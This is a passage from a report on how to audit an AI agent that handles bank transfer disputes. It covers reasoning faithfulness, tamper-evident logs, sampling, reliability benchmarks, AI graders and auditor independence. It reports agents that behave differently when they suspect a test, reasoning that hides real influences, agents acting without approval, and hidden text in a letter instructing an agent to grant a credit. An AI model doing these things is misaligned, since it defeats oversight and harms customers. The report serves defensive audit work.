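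In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working text but only 28.6% of their final answers. A bank that keeps only the final answers would therefore lose most of these acknowledgements.

These percentages are approximate. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The experiment also used exam questions, not tool calls, and newer models have replaced most of those tested. Still, the variation between models means that a bank can't assume its model's reasoning is faithful, and a model update could change how often it is.

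The reasoning may still be worth keeping. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task, and others that models may continue writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. The transfer-dispute agent probably needs its written steps to count ten business days around a public holiday, but it may not need them to form an impression that a customer is lying.

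Stated reasoning is therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If the agent writes that it will skip the account history because the case is nearly due, the auditor should check for that breach. If it writes that it rejected a claim because the password was correct, the note about the frequent complainer could still have been the cause. The auditor can test this by running the stored case many times both with and without the note. A clear difference in the rejection rate would be much better evidence of the cause than the agent's explanation.

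### Four grades of evidence

Even an accurate record is weak evidence if someone could have changed it without leaving a trace. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade records from 0 to 3 according to whose tampering an auditor could detect.

| Grade | Record | Tampering an auditor can detect | Tampering that remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own report | None | Any |
| 1 | A log that the provider or operator controls | Changes by the agent | Changes by the operator, host or provider |
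| 2 | A signed log with an outside witness | Changes by any of them after the log reaches the witness | False entries that the provider makes beforehand |
| 3 | A record made under hardware attestation | False entries made beforehand, too | Compromise of the protected hardware or its keys |

Grade 2 depends on hashes. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. The same record always gives the same fingerprint, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second record that matches. A hash chain uses this to tie entries together:

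1. The recorder writes the first entry, "Credit due by 23 March", and computes its hash, say 7c1e. (Real hashes are much longer.)
2. It includes 7c1e in the second entry, which describes the transaction query, and hashes that whole entry to get b204.
3. It includes b204 in the third entry, and so on, so the last hash depends on every entry before it.
4. The auditor recomputes the hashes. If someone has changed 23 March to 16 March, the first entry no longer gives 7c1e, and the second entry exposes the change.

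Even with a hash chain, someone who controls the whole log can change the first entry and recompute everything after it. Digital signatures help by showing which key signed each entry, but the operator may hold the key. The bank therefore sends the latest hash to an outside witness, perhaps every evening. If a manager rewrites the March entries in August, the new chain won't match the hashes the witness has kept since March. The witness also prevents the bank from showing one version of the log to its auditor and another to its regulator. It receives only the hashes, so it never sees customer data.

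Large logs usually arrange the hashes as a tree. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of 10,000, the bank supplies only 14 other hashes, because 14 doublings cover up to 16,384 entries. A similar proof shows that a later log still contains all the earlier entries in the same order.

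A witness can't tell whether an entry was true when it arrived. If the software records that a limit check ran when it didn't, the chain preserves the false entry. Someone could also change an entry on the day it was made, before the evening hash goes out. Sending hashes more often shortens that window.

Grade 3 guards against false entries by using hardware attestation, which is unrelated to an accountant's attestation report, to restrict which code can sign them. The agent's software runs in a protected part of a processor, which measures the code and configuration and signs a report of what it loaded. The key that signs the log entries is tied to that report. An auditor can compare the measurement with the approved version and confirm that only this code could have signed the entries. This proves which code ran but doesn't show that the code was right, so the bank's faulty instructions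 would pass if they were the approved version. If the bank runs its own orchestration this way, it still has no such proof for the vendor's language model unless the vendor does the same.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's evidence by the weakest record its conclusion depends on. This rule is sensible for a single chain of records, but it undervalues corroboration. The call-centre log and the ledger are both grade 1 if the bank controls them, but different departments run them, and someone would have to falsify both to hide a late credit. For many questions about the transfer-dispute agent, comparing the two records will be cheaper than special hardware and nearly as convincing. The higher grades are worth more where the trace is the only evidence, as when the auditor asks what the agent read before it rejected a claim.

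### Records that are genuine but incomplete

None of these grades measures coverage, meaning how much of what happened a record includes. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with figures from Certisyn, a company that monitors public web pages and records their hashes. Its register covered 3,413 addresses and 4,734 observations. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the reading was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the most its software would accept. The hashes of those readings were correct, and Certisyn could have had them signed and witnessed, but they were evidence only about the beginning of each page.

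In the same data, 294 of the 298 pages whose content changed between observations kept the same number of bytes, so a check that compared only length would have missed almost 99% of the changes. These figures describe web pages, so they don't predict how often an agent's records are incomplete. But the same faults can easily occur in a bank. A transaction query might cut off long account histories, and a length check would miss a change from "$640" to "$460".

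An auditor can test whether the traces are complete by starting from the effects of the agent's actions. In the illustration, the auditor lists every provisional credit that the ledger attributes to the agent's account and looks for the matching trace. If the ledger has 3,120 credits and the bank has traces for only 3,112, the agent or someone using its account posted eight credits that have no trace. Starting from the traces wouldn't reveal them. Rejected claims are harder to check because they leave no posting in the ledger, so the auditor has to start from customers' calls and letters.

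The bank can also design the system to make unrecorded actions difficult. Rhodes and Kang give only one component the credentials to make lasting changes, and require it to get a sealed receipt from the recorder before each change. If the posting function works this way and no other account can post credits, a missing trace means someone leaked a credential or broke the rule. The forgotten pilot account in the September audit would have defeated this arrangement, which is one reason to complete the inventory first.

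### Three technical proposals

Some researchers want computers to produce evidence that auditors can check automatically. Their proposals prove quite different things, and the bank's late credits are a useful test of each.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues create machine-readable compliance records for AI by adapting OSCAL, a format that NIST developed for security controls and that the US government requires for approving cloud services. They add 16 properties, including the threshold for a test, the reason for choosing it, the risk it addresses and whether a failure should block the system or only raise a warning. While a model trains or runs, the software records hashes of the data and model and lists the other software in use. If a test fails, the software creates a task to correct the problem.

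This shows which checks were run on which data, and what the results were. It saves the auditor from reconstructing old tests and makes missing justifications obvious. The researchers tried it on a credit-scoring model and a model that labels organs in CT scans, but not on a language model or an agent, and monitoring after launch was outside their scope. One of them founded the company that maintains the software. In the bank's case, a check that used the agent's own deadlines would record full compliance.

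Auditors still have to examine the numbers when evidence comes in a standard format. In the credit test, the reported ratio between men's and women's outcomes was 0.818, which passes because it is above the minimum of 0.80. A breakdown by sex in the same paper gives rates of 35.16% and 27.68%, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The two ratios may measure different things, but an auditor would have to find out before accepting the pass.

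*Runtime proof of execution.* Rhodes and Kang, of the software company AlphaBitCore, want evidence that an agent stayed within its authority. A signed contract fixes what the agent may do and for how long. A gateway allows or denies each action, a separate component carries out the allowed ones, and a recorder seals the results in a hash chain. A program then checks five conditions: the task began with a valid authorisation, every action with an effect had permission, denied actions had no effect, nobody altered the sequence, and the stored context matches the record.

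In 10,000 trials of each type of attack, the prototype rejected every trace in which the researchers had bypassed the gateway or altered entries, and it accepted all the unaltered ones. Rhodes and Kang point out that this follows from the design and confirms only that the mechanism works. They ran it on a single machine and didn't test attackers who had stolen a signing key. For an auditor, the method would be excellent evidence that the $1,000 limit operated throughout a period. It would also certify all the late credits, since the agent had permission to post them. The proof covers only compliance with the contract, so somebody still has to compare the contract with the law.

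*Zero-knowledge audits.* A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira et al., 2025) applies this to a bank that wants to keep its credit model secret. The bank publishes a hash of the approved model. It can then prove that this model produced a given score from approved data, and the auditor can check the proof without seeing the model.

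Proving a model's output takes much longer than producing it. On the researchers' computer, a small credit model took about 7 microseconds to produce a score and roughly 740 milliseconds to prove it, over 100,000 times as long. The largest model they tested took about 8 seconds and had 3.5 million parameters, while language models have billions. The researchers cite a less computationally demanding method that checks a 7-billion-parameter language model by sampling and relies on several parties not colluding. It needed 22.1 seconds for one token (a word or part of a word), so a 500-token reply would take about three hours. In the studies they cite, protected hardware typically at most doubled the running time, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

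The proof also covers only the model whose hash the bank published, so a dishonest bank could prove results from the approved model while using another to serve customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend guarding against this with hardware attestation or a log that ties every served answer to the approved model. Even then, the proof would cover only one calculation within an agentic system. It suits a disputed credit score from a small, secret model better than the transfer-dispute agent, whose main fault was in plain text that the bank could show the auditor directly.

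### What full traces cost

Storage is rarely a good reason to discard a trace. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, a record of 25 events compressed to 3.2 kilobytes. At that size, the transfer-dispute agent's 10,000 cases would need 32 megabytes a year. The stored letters, prompts and tool responses could add ten to a hundred times as much, up to about 3 gigabytes. The sealing and permission checks added about 2.7 milliseconds, or 66%, to a 4-millisecond task, but a customer wouldn't notice that in a dispute that takes days. The larger expense is probably the staff who maintain the system and read the records.

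The loss of privacy is the more serious drawback. A full trace may hold months of a customer's purchases, including payments to a clinic or a political party. The reasoning may also include guesses that the bank would never put in a letter, such as that a customer seems confused. Anyone who can search the traces can see this, so the bank has to restrict and log access to them as it does for the accounts. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that higher grades of evidence require keeping more data in more durable form. They suggest making records tamper-evident only when an audit conclusion will depend on them.

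A hash chain can also conflict with a duty to delete data, because removing an entry breaks the chain. The bank can avoid this by storing the customer's data separately and putting only its hash in the chain. When the legal retention period ends, the bank deletes the data and the chain stays intact. The bank should mix a random secret into each hash and delete the secret along with the data. Otherwise, someone could guess a short entry such as a date or an amount and use the hash to confirm the guess.

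The bank might keep the list of actions for every case for the full retention period, but keep the prompts and tool responses only until customers can no longer dispute the outcome. Whatever it chooses, it should set the rule before it knows how the cases turn out. If it keeps full traces only when customers complain, the auditor will have no full traces for customers who received their money late and never noticed.

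## How much testing supports a conclusion about an agent that varies from run to run?

Even with a complete trace for every dispute, the auditor has to decide how many disputes to examine. Auditors often test an automated control in ordinary software on just one case. They need to test an agent on many more, and the number depends on how low a failure rate the auditor wants to support, how many types of case the agent handles and how often the bank changes the agent.

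### Why one test can be enough for ordinary software

A program that calculates interest correctly for one account will do so for the next million, unless someone changes the program or its table of rates. In 2001 the Journal of Accountancy told auditors that the "inherent consistency of IT processing" might let them test less. AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, uses the same phrase in its version of the international standard on responding to audit risks.

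PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing internal control over financial reporting, lets auditors test a fully automated control once and use the result as a baseline in later years. Each year they must confirm that the control hasn't changed and that the company's controls over program changes and access still work. This approach works best when the control corresponds to a defined program, the software rarely changes, and a reliable record shows when each program was compiled. Auditors still have to set a new baseline from time to time.

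The transfer-dispute agent's $1,000 limit fits this description because a short program compares two numbers. The auditor can try $1,000.00 and $1,000.01 and then check the change log. The agent's decision to reject a claim doesn't fit, because the model works out each decision afresh from the instructions, the customer's letter and its notes, and no defined program contains the rule. The PCAOB considers the baseline method especially effective for purchased software whose code the customer can't modify. The customer can't modify a hosted language model's code either, but the vendor can replace the model at any time.

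COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from a group of five US accounting and audit bodies, describes generative AI as "probabilistic, not deterministic" and advises firms to treat its outputs as claims that need validation. One correct rejection shows that the agent can make the right decision, but the auditor needs to know how often it does.

### How many cases to sample

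Auditors can use attribute sampling to determine how much testing a conclusion needs. They draw cases at random and mark each as a pass or a failure against one criterion. If the agent fails a share *p* of all cases, one random case passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random cases all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the true failure rate is 5%, the chance of drawing 59 cases without a failure is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, and a higher rate would make that chance smaller. An auditor who finds no failures in 59 cases can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%. To support a rate below 1%, the auditor needs 299 cases without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. The number of cases needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate. It hardly depends on the size of the population, so 59 cases are about as informative for 50,000 disputes as for five million.

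| Conclusion at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |

The 95% describes the test method, under which an agent with a failure rate of 5% or more would pass less than one time in twenty. It isn't the probability that this agent's failure rate is below 5%.

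GAO (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, applies the same arithmetic in its *Financial Audit Manual*. Its auditors generally tolerate a non-compliance rate of 5%. They test at least 32 transactions, at 80% confidence, if they consider the agency's compliance controls effective, and at least 58, at 95%, if they don't. (Strictly, 58 clean cases give 94.9%.)

If one of 59 cases fails, the auditor can support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 7.8%. Reading another 34 cases to reach the table's figure of 93 gives the agent a second chance to pass, and an agent with a 5% failure rate would pass this two-stage test about 7.5% of the time. GAO tells auditors to consult a sampling specialist before they enlarge a sample.

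A small sample can also lead an auditor to fail a good agent. If the true failure rate is 1%, a sample of 59 cases will contain at least one failure about 45% of the time. If the auditor plans from the start to read 93 cases and allow one failure, the same agent will fail the test only 24% of the time.

In the September audit of the illustrative bank, 14 of 60 phoned-in disputes had late credits. The best estimate of the failure rate is 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 13% to 36%. A single late credit would have established that the bank broke the law, so the auditor needed the sample of 60 only to estimate how widespread the problem was.

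### Types of case and versions of the agent

A sample supports a conclusion about the average of the population it came from. Suppose 150 of the bank's 5,000 disputes concern new accounts, and the agent mishandles all of them but no others. The overall failure rate is 3%. A random sample of 59 would contain none of these disputes about 17% of the time, and the auditor would then correctly conclude that the overall rate was below 5%, even though the agent had mishandled every dispute about a new account.

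The auditor therefore needs a separate sample for each type of case that requires its own conclusion. GAO similarly advises that when an agency's offices have controls different enough to form separate populations, auditors should sample each population and evaluate the results separately. Four types of dispute would need four samples of 59, or 236 cases in all. Small groups need slightly fewer, so 46 of the 150 new-account disputes would be enough. It is useful to divide cases by facts that change the legal answer or how the agent reaches it, such as whether the customer phoned or wrote and whether the claim exceeds $1,000.

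Agents can be much worse at one type of case than at others. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents analytical tasks in three groups, labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". In the "divert" group, 11 of 13 agents didn't get a single task right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of them. One model was unreliable on "stop" tasks and steadier on "go" tasks, and another showed the reverse.

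The auditor may also need to test each version of an agent separately. AUASB wants auditors to consider controls separately if a firm used substantially different ones at different times. The transfer-dispute agent ran on four versions of its instructions between January and June. If the auditor spreads 60 cases evenly over them, each version gets 15, and finding no failures in 15 cases supports only the conclusion that the version's failure rate is below 18%. The auditor can pool two versions if a comparison of their texts shows that the change couldn't affect the criterion. This is easy to argue if only the greeting in a letter changed, but very hard if the language model changed.

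ISACA's *From Sample-Based Testing to Continuous Assurance* argues that "the math has stopped working" on samples of 25 for systems that change several times a day. The calculation is still valid, and 25 cases without a failure still support a failure rate below about 11%. But if the system changed 100 times during the period, that figure describes a mixture of versions, most of which the firm no longer uses.

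### Differences between cases and between runs

An agent that fails in 10% of sampled disputes might always fail on a particular tenth of disputes, or it might have a 10% chance of failing on any dispute. The auditor can't tell which from the sample because each dispute went through the agent only once. To find out, the auditor has to run the same stored cases several times.

Researchers summarise repeated runs of a case with pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs succeed. If an agent has a 90% chance of success in each run, independently of the others, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If it instead always succeeds on 90% of cases and always fails on the rest, its pass^8 is 90%, although its average success rate is the same. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore also sorts tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none.

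In the bank example, the agent normally handles each dispute once, so the average determines how many customers receive the wrong result. The reruns help the bank choose a remedy. If the agent always fails on joint accounts, the bank can send those disputes to staff. If it fails at random, the bank can't tell in advance which disputes to send, so it needs a check on every case. Random failures also mean that two customers with identical claims can get different answers.

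Mirto and colleagues conclude that validation has to define which variation is acceptable instead of only testing for exact reproducibility. The bank might let the wording of a letter vary but require the same deadline every time.

Rerunning the same cases is no substitute for testing more cases. An auditor who runs five disputes 60 times each has 300 results, but can't use them to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. If the agent behaves the same way every time it sees a given dispute, the 300 results contain no more information than five.

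### How consistent agents are

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, running each task eight times. Half the tasks were single assignments. In the other half, a simulated colleague supplied information, approved payments and sometimes changed the instructions. An attempt passed only if it met every requirement. The table shows the results for the 25 tasks with a colleague.

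| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 18 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 14 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 19 | 1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 22 | 0 |

Grok could do the most tasks but none dependably, while Sol was steadier on a smaller number. Sol did best on the single assignments, averaging 55% and passing eight of 25 tasks every time. The 95% interval around that average runs from 39.5% to 70% because Rupawalla kept the eight attempts at each task together when calculating it. Treating the 200 attempts as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow interval of about 48% to 62%.

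On nine of the tasks that required approval, the agents went ahead with the transaction in 255 attempts, and 41 of those had no approval or didn't match the approved amount. Grok had no such failures in 67 attempts, but because these came from only nine tasks, they are weaker evidence for a failure rate below 5% than they appear. Other failures were much more consistent. On a task about returned goods, the four models charged the customer twice for the same fees in 27 of 32 attempts, so a second opinion from another model would probably have confirmed the mistake. Rupawalla doesn't extend the results from these 50 tasks to banking work in general.

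Older models did worse on a test closer to a dispute desk. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulated 97 customer-service conversations, some about disputed transactions, in which agents had to find the bank's rules among about 700 documents. The best set-up succeeded in 25.5% of single attempts, and no set-up succeeded in all four attempts on more than 13.4% of tasks. Giving the agents the documents they needed raised the best success rate to just 39.7%, so finding them was only part of the difficulty.

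In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released over 24 months, five times per task on general-assistant and customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The consistency measure counts a task that always fails as perfectly consistent, so it has to be read alongside accuracy. The models generally handled simulated software faults well, but many were sensitive to rewording of the same request. An auditor who reruns stored disputes should therefore also try paraphrases of the customer's letter.

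An agent can reach the same decision in every run while taking different steps to get there. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs of synthetic compliance and data-repair tasks. In one set-up, the agent reached the same decision in every run for 84% of cases but used its tools in the same order for only 26%. Some of these differences would matter to an auditor. For example, when a record had a negative trade price, the agent quarantined it in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a person in only one. The 84% may be too high, because the software filled in a default decision whenever it couldn't find one in the agent's answer.

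An agent's inputs to its tools vary more from run to run than the order in which it calls them. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) cites a study of six models on 19 tasks in which the order of tool calls had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, while the consistency of the inputs was 0.69. For a bank, a different input could mean a different account or amount. The paper's own experiments added a program that checked each plan before the agent could call a tool and rejected any that didn't fit a fixed format. Measured reproducibility then reached 100% in all four test conditions. A reproducible plan can still be wrong, but an auditor needs fewer runs to detect the error.

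### Three kinds of test

Auditors can sample real cases, run prepared scenarios with known answers, or attack the system to make it fail. Only a random sample of real cases lets them estimate how often the agent fails in use.

| Test | Example for the transfer-dispute agent (illustration) | What a clean result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of real cases | 59 phoned-in disputes from January to June | A limit on the failure rate for such disputes in that period | Rare situations may not appear, and any harm has already happened |
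| Set scenarios | A customer phones on 31 December about an account opened three weeks earlier | The agent can handle the situations the auditor thought of | The mix of scenarios differs from the mix of real cases |
| Adversarial test | A letter with hidden text that tells the agent to grant the credit at once | These attacks, with this much effort, didn't work | Someone more skilled may succeed |

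If an agent passes 90 of 100 scenarios, its failure rate in use may not be 10%. For example, half the scenarios may involve public holidays, which affect few real disputes. Scenarios are better for testing rare situations, and for testing a new version before customers encounter it. Their answer keys also need checking. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known customer-service test because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

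An adversarial test has no meaningful failure rate, since the tester keeps trying until something works. One success in 1,000 attempts is still a serious finding, because a criminal can repeat the attack that worked.

### Checking every case

For some criteria, the auditor doesn't need a sample. AUASB notes that software can test an entire population of transactions. The auditor in the illustration could use the call-centre log and the ledger to recalculate the deadline for all 5,000 disputes and list every late credit. This removes the uncertainty of sampling, but not errors in the rule or the data. If the program omits a public holiday, it will miscalculate the deadline for every dispute that spans that day.

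Fixed rules can grade much of an agent's work when the right answer is known in advance. *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that for 96 of the 97 tasks Shi and colleagues created, a program can grade the agent by comparing the database's final state with the correct one. In a real dispute, nobody can look up whether the customer authorised the transfer, so there is no known correct answer to compare against.

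A rule can also test too little. One of Rupawalla's tasks was to divide $40,000 among three business partners. In 15 of 32 attempts, the agent paid out exactly $40,000 but gave one partner $165 too much and the others too little. A check on the total would have passed all 15. In another task, a test case included a message falsely telling a customer that the bank had released and shipped a vehicle title. It passed every fixed check because the payments were correct, so someone had to read the message to catch the error.

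### AI graders

Since people can't read 5,000 letters, many firms will want a language model to grade them. Such graders make mistakes, as when AI judges took an agent's confident wording as a sign that it had finished. Rupawalla had two models grade the same attempts, and they agreed on 97.0% of the individual criteria for single assignments and 96.4% for tasks with a colleague. Both graders can make the same mistake, and a grader may share blind spots with the agent it grades. But when two graders give opposite verdicts, one of them is wrong, so a 3% disagreement rate means their average error rate is at least 1.5%. An auditor who wants to support a claim that an agent's failure rate is below 1% can't rely on such a grader alone.

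Suppose a grader catches 90% of wrongful rejections but also flags 5% of proper ones. If 50 of 5,000 rejections are wrongful, it will flag 45 of them and about 248 proper ones. Only 15% of its flags will be right, and counting every flag as a failure will give a failure rate of almost 6% when the true rate is 1%.

The auditor can correct the estimate if the grader's error rates are known:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

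Here that gives (5.85% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 1%. But if the auditor believes the false-alarm rate is 4% instead of 5%, the estimate more than doubles, to 2.2%. People therefore need to grade a sizeable random sample of the same cases, including ones the AI grader passed, without seeing its verdicts. The detection rate is harder to measure because wrongful rejections are rare, so the auditor may have to add some invented ones. A grader with uncertain error rates can still help the auditor find bad cases to read, as long as the estimate of the failure rate comes from the random sample.

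### Agents that recognise a test

Testing with scenarios and attacks also relies on the agent behaving the same way in a test as it does at work. An agent that recognises a test may act more carefully than it would with real customers, so a clean result may not carry over.

Some agents suspected they were being tested in Rupawalla's banking tasks. While developing the benchmark, he found that a Gemini agent had considered posting a single $204 credit. It posted credits of $121 and $83 instead because it believed "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions". The customer would have received the right amount either way. Another agent described an email as "likely planted" and wondered whether the task was a trap. Rupawalla removed some of the conspicuous clues and ran more tests.

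An auditor can make the agent less likely to recognize a test by building scenarios from real disputes and placing them in the live queue, as the September audit did with its planted requests. The agent may still recognize a test without mentioning it in the trace, since a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. If the agent does much better on the scenarios than on a random sample of similar real disputes, the auditor should base the conclusion on the real disputes.

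## Who can audit an agentic system, and can another AI do it?

A well-chosen sample of disputes is little use if the auditor can't get the records, doesn't understand them or has a reason to withhold the result. A bank can have its internal auditors examine an agent, pay an outside firm, or accept an auditor that someone else appoints. Each choice has a different weakness, and all three kinds of auditor may use AI for part of the work.

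### Three kinds of auditor

| | Internal audit | A firm the bank pays | An auditor someone else appoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Reports to the board, but depends on the bank for pay and promotion | Wants the bank to hire it again | Has no fee from the bank to lose, but may favour whoever appointed it |
| Access | The bank's own records all year round; nothing at vendors unless a contract allows it | What the engagement letter grants, often for a few weeks | Whatever the law or a contract lets it demand |
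| Skill | Knows the bank's systems and rules, but may have nobody who understands language models | Can share AI specialists among many clients, but has to learn the bank's systems | Depends on the appointing body's budget; may be able to compare several banks |

Which weakness matters most depends on the fault. Internal audit was in a good position to find the illustrative bank's late credits, because the work needed call-centre records and knowledge of Regulation E but no AI specialist. An outside firm would probably be better at testing whether hidden text in a customer's letter can hijack the agent. If executives had known about the late credits and kept quiet, the bank's customers would have needed an auditor whom those executives could neither pay nor dismiss.

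The third party that appoints an auditor doesn't have to be a regulator. The two smaller banks that use the transfer-dispute agent could jointly hire one, and they would want to know about any problems because they are responsible for their own breaches of Regulation E. But they would need a contract that obliges the larger bank to give the auditor access to its records, which is much easier to negotiate before they sign up than afterwards.

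### The parts a vendor runs

All three kinds of auditor have limited access to an agent when a vendor runs part of it. The Federal Reserve's guidance on models acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or method behind a vendor's product. It still recommends that the bank learn about the product's design, development data and performance, and keep comparing the output with real outcomes. The guidance excludes agents, but its advice is also sensible for a hosted language model. The bank can read the vendor's documents and test the model on its own disputes. It usually can't inspect the training data or the filters on the vendor's servers, or confirm that a version name refers to exactly the same system in June as in January.

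A bank can inspect a vendor only if a contract or a law gives it that right. In joint guidance issued in 2023, US bank regulators suggested that banks consider audit rights when they negotiate with vendors. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires contracts for technology services that support a critical or important function to give the bank, its appointed auditor and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. EU rules also let banks share one auditor, because a vendor with thousands of customers can't host a separate inspection for each.

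A visit to a data centre won't explain why an agent rejected a claim, however. An auditor of the transfer-dispute agent would get more from a contract that requires the vendor to:

- keep each dated model version available for a year after it is replaced, so the auditor can rerun old cases;
- give notice before it changes the model or the filters around it;
- keep its records of the bank's requests for as long as customers can dispute a decision;
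- name the model behind every product it sells to the bank, including audit tools.

SOC reports fill only some of the gaps. The smaller banks received the bank's own SOC 2 report in August. If it leaves out the model vendor, they also need the vendor's report. If the vendor's report covers October to March and the bank's covers January to June, no auditor has tested the vendor's controls for April to June. The vendor may offer a letter stating that nothing important has changed since March, but the letter is management's own statement and carries no assurance.

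The bank can check for unannounced changes to a hosted model or its filters by running the same stored disputes every night. Suppose it runs 100 disputes, the agent normally gets 2% wrong at random, and the bank investigates whenever it sees six or more errors. False alarms would occur about once every two months. An update that raises the error rate to 10% would trigger an investigation on 94% of nights, but one that raises it to 4% would do so on only 21%, so a small deterioration could go unnoticed for several days. A change that affects only disputes unlike the stored ones might never be detected.

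### The outside auditors at AI developers

Model developers may soon have outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A developer sets up controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team checks those controls. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

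In December the companies agreed to each hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

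These audits could help a bank assess one serious risk of giving an agent credentials, because the accord covers models that access technical systems in unintended ways. If an auditor concluded that a developer's controls against this worked, the bank's auditor could use the conclusion as evidence about one component. Few customers could get the same access as the developer's auditor on their own.

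But the reports go to the developer's board, so a bank would have to negotiate for a copy or a summary. The auditors may also start work before the minimum standards exist, and so without settled criteria. Their role is unclear too, because the White House's statement says they will "monitor model safety", while the accord says they will assess the developer's controls. An auditor that did both would be reviewing its own work. Microsoft and Amazon, which host other developers' models for many businesses, aren't among the six, so the audits may not cover the servers a bank actually uses. And no audit of a developer can show whether a bank's instructions start the ten business days on the right date. Banks should ask for the reports, but they can't yet plan their own audits around them.

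### Why a second AI may add little

An AI auditor can read all 5,000 disputes in the time a person needs for a few dozen, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander use "substrate" for the technical components that an AI system depends on and whose faults it inherits, such as its model family, alignment data, tools, guardrails and hosting. Two systems that share a component can fail together. If hidden text in a letter leads the agent to grant a credit, the same text may well lead an auditor running on the same model to judge the credit proper.

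Rules on auditor independence mostly ignore technology shared between the auditor and the system being audited. For example, New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its definition of an independent auditor covers only the auditor's relationships.

As with two checks inside one agent, the damage depends on how strongly the misses are correlated. If the agent misses a fault with probability *a* and the auditor with probability *b*, and their misses have correlation *r*, both miss it with probability

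*ab* + *r*√[*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)]

Suppose an agent misses 10% of faults and its auditor misses 20%. If their misses are independent, 2% of all faults are missed by both, so the auditor catches four-fifths of the faults the agent misses. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same 8% of faults, and the auditor catches only one-fifth of the agent's misses.

A bank might try to solve this by using a panel of AI judges. To see how much that helps, score each judge 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. If every judge has the same miss rate *p*, each score has variance *v* = *p*(1 − *p*), and any two scores have covariance *rv*. The average score of *n* judges has variance

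[*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*] ÷ *n*² = (*v* ÷ *n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The average of *m* independent judges has variance *v* ÷ *m*. The two variances are equal when

*m* = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are therefore worth 9 ÷ 4.52, or about two independent judges. As the panel grows, *m* approaches 1 ÷ *r*, so even a thousand such judges would be worth only 2.3.

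Ghanem and Al-Bander derived the 0.44 from a rounded result in Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. The judges came from seven model families and decided, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about one time in eleven.

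People disagreed about many of those sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. The judges also included older models, such as GPT-4o, but better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and also found correlated errors, even with the vendors' higher-tier products.

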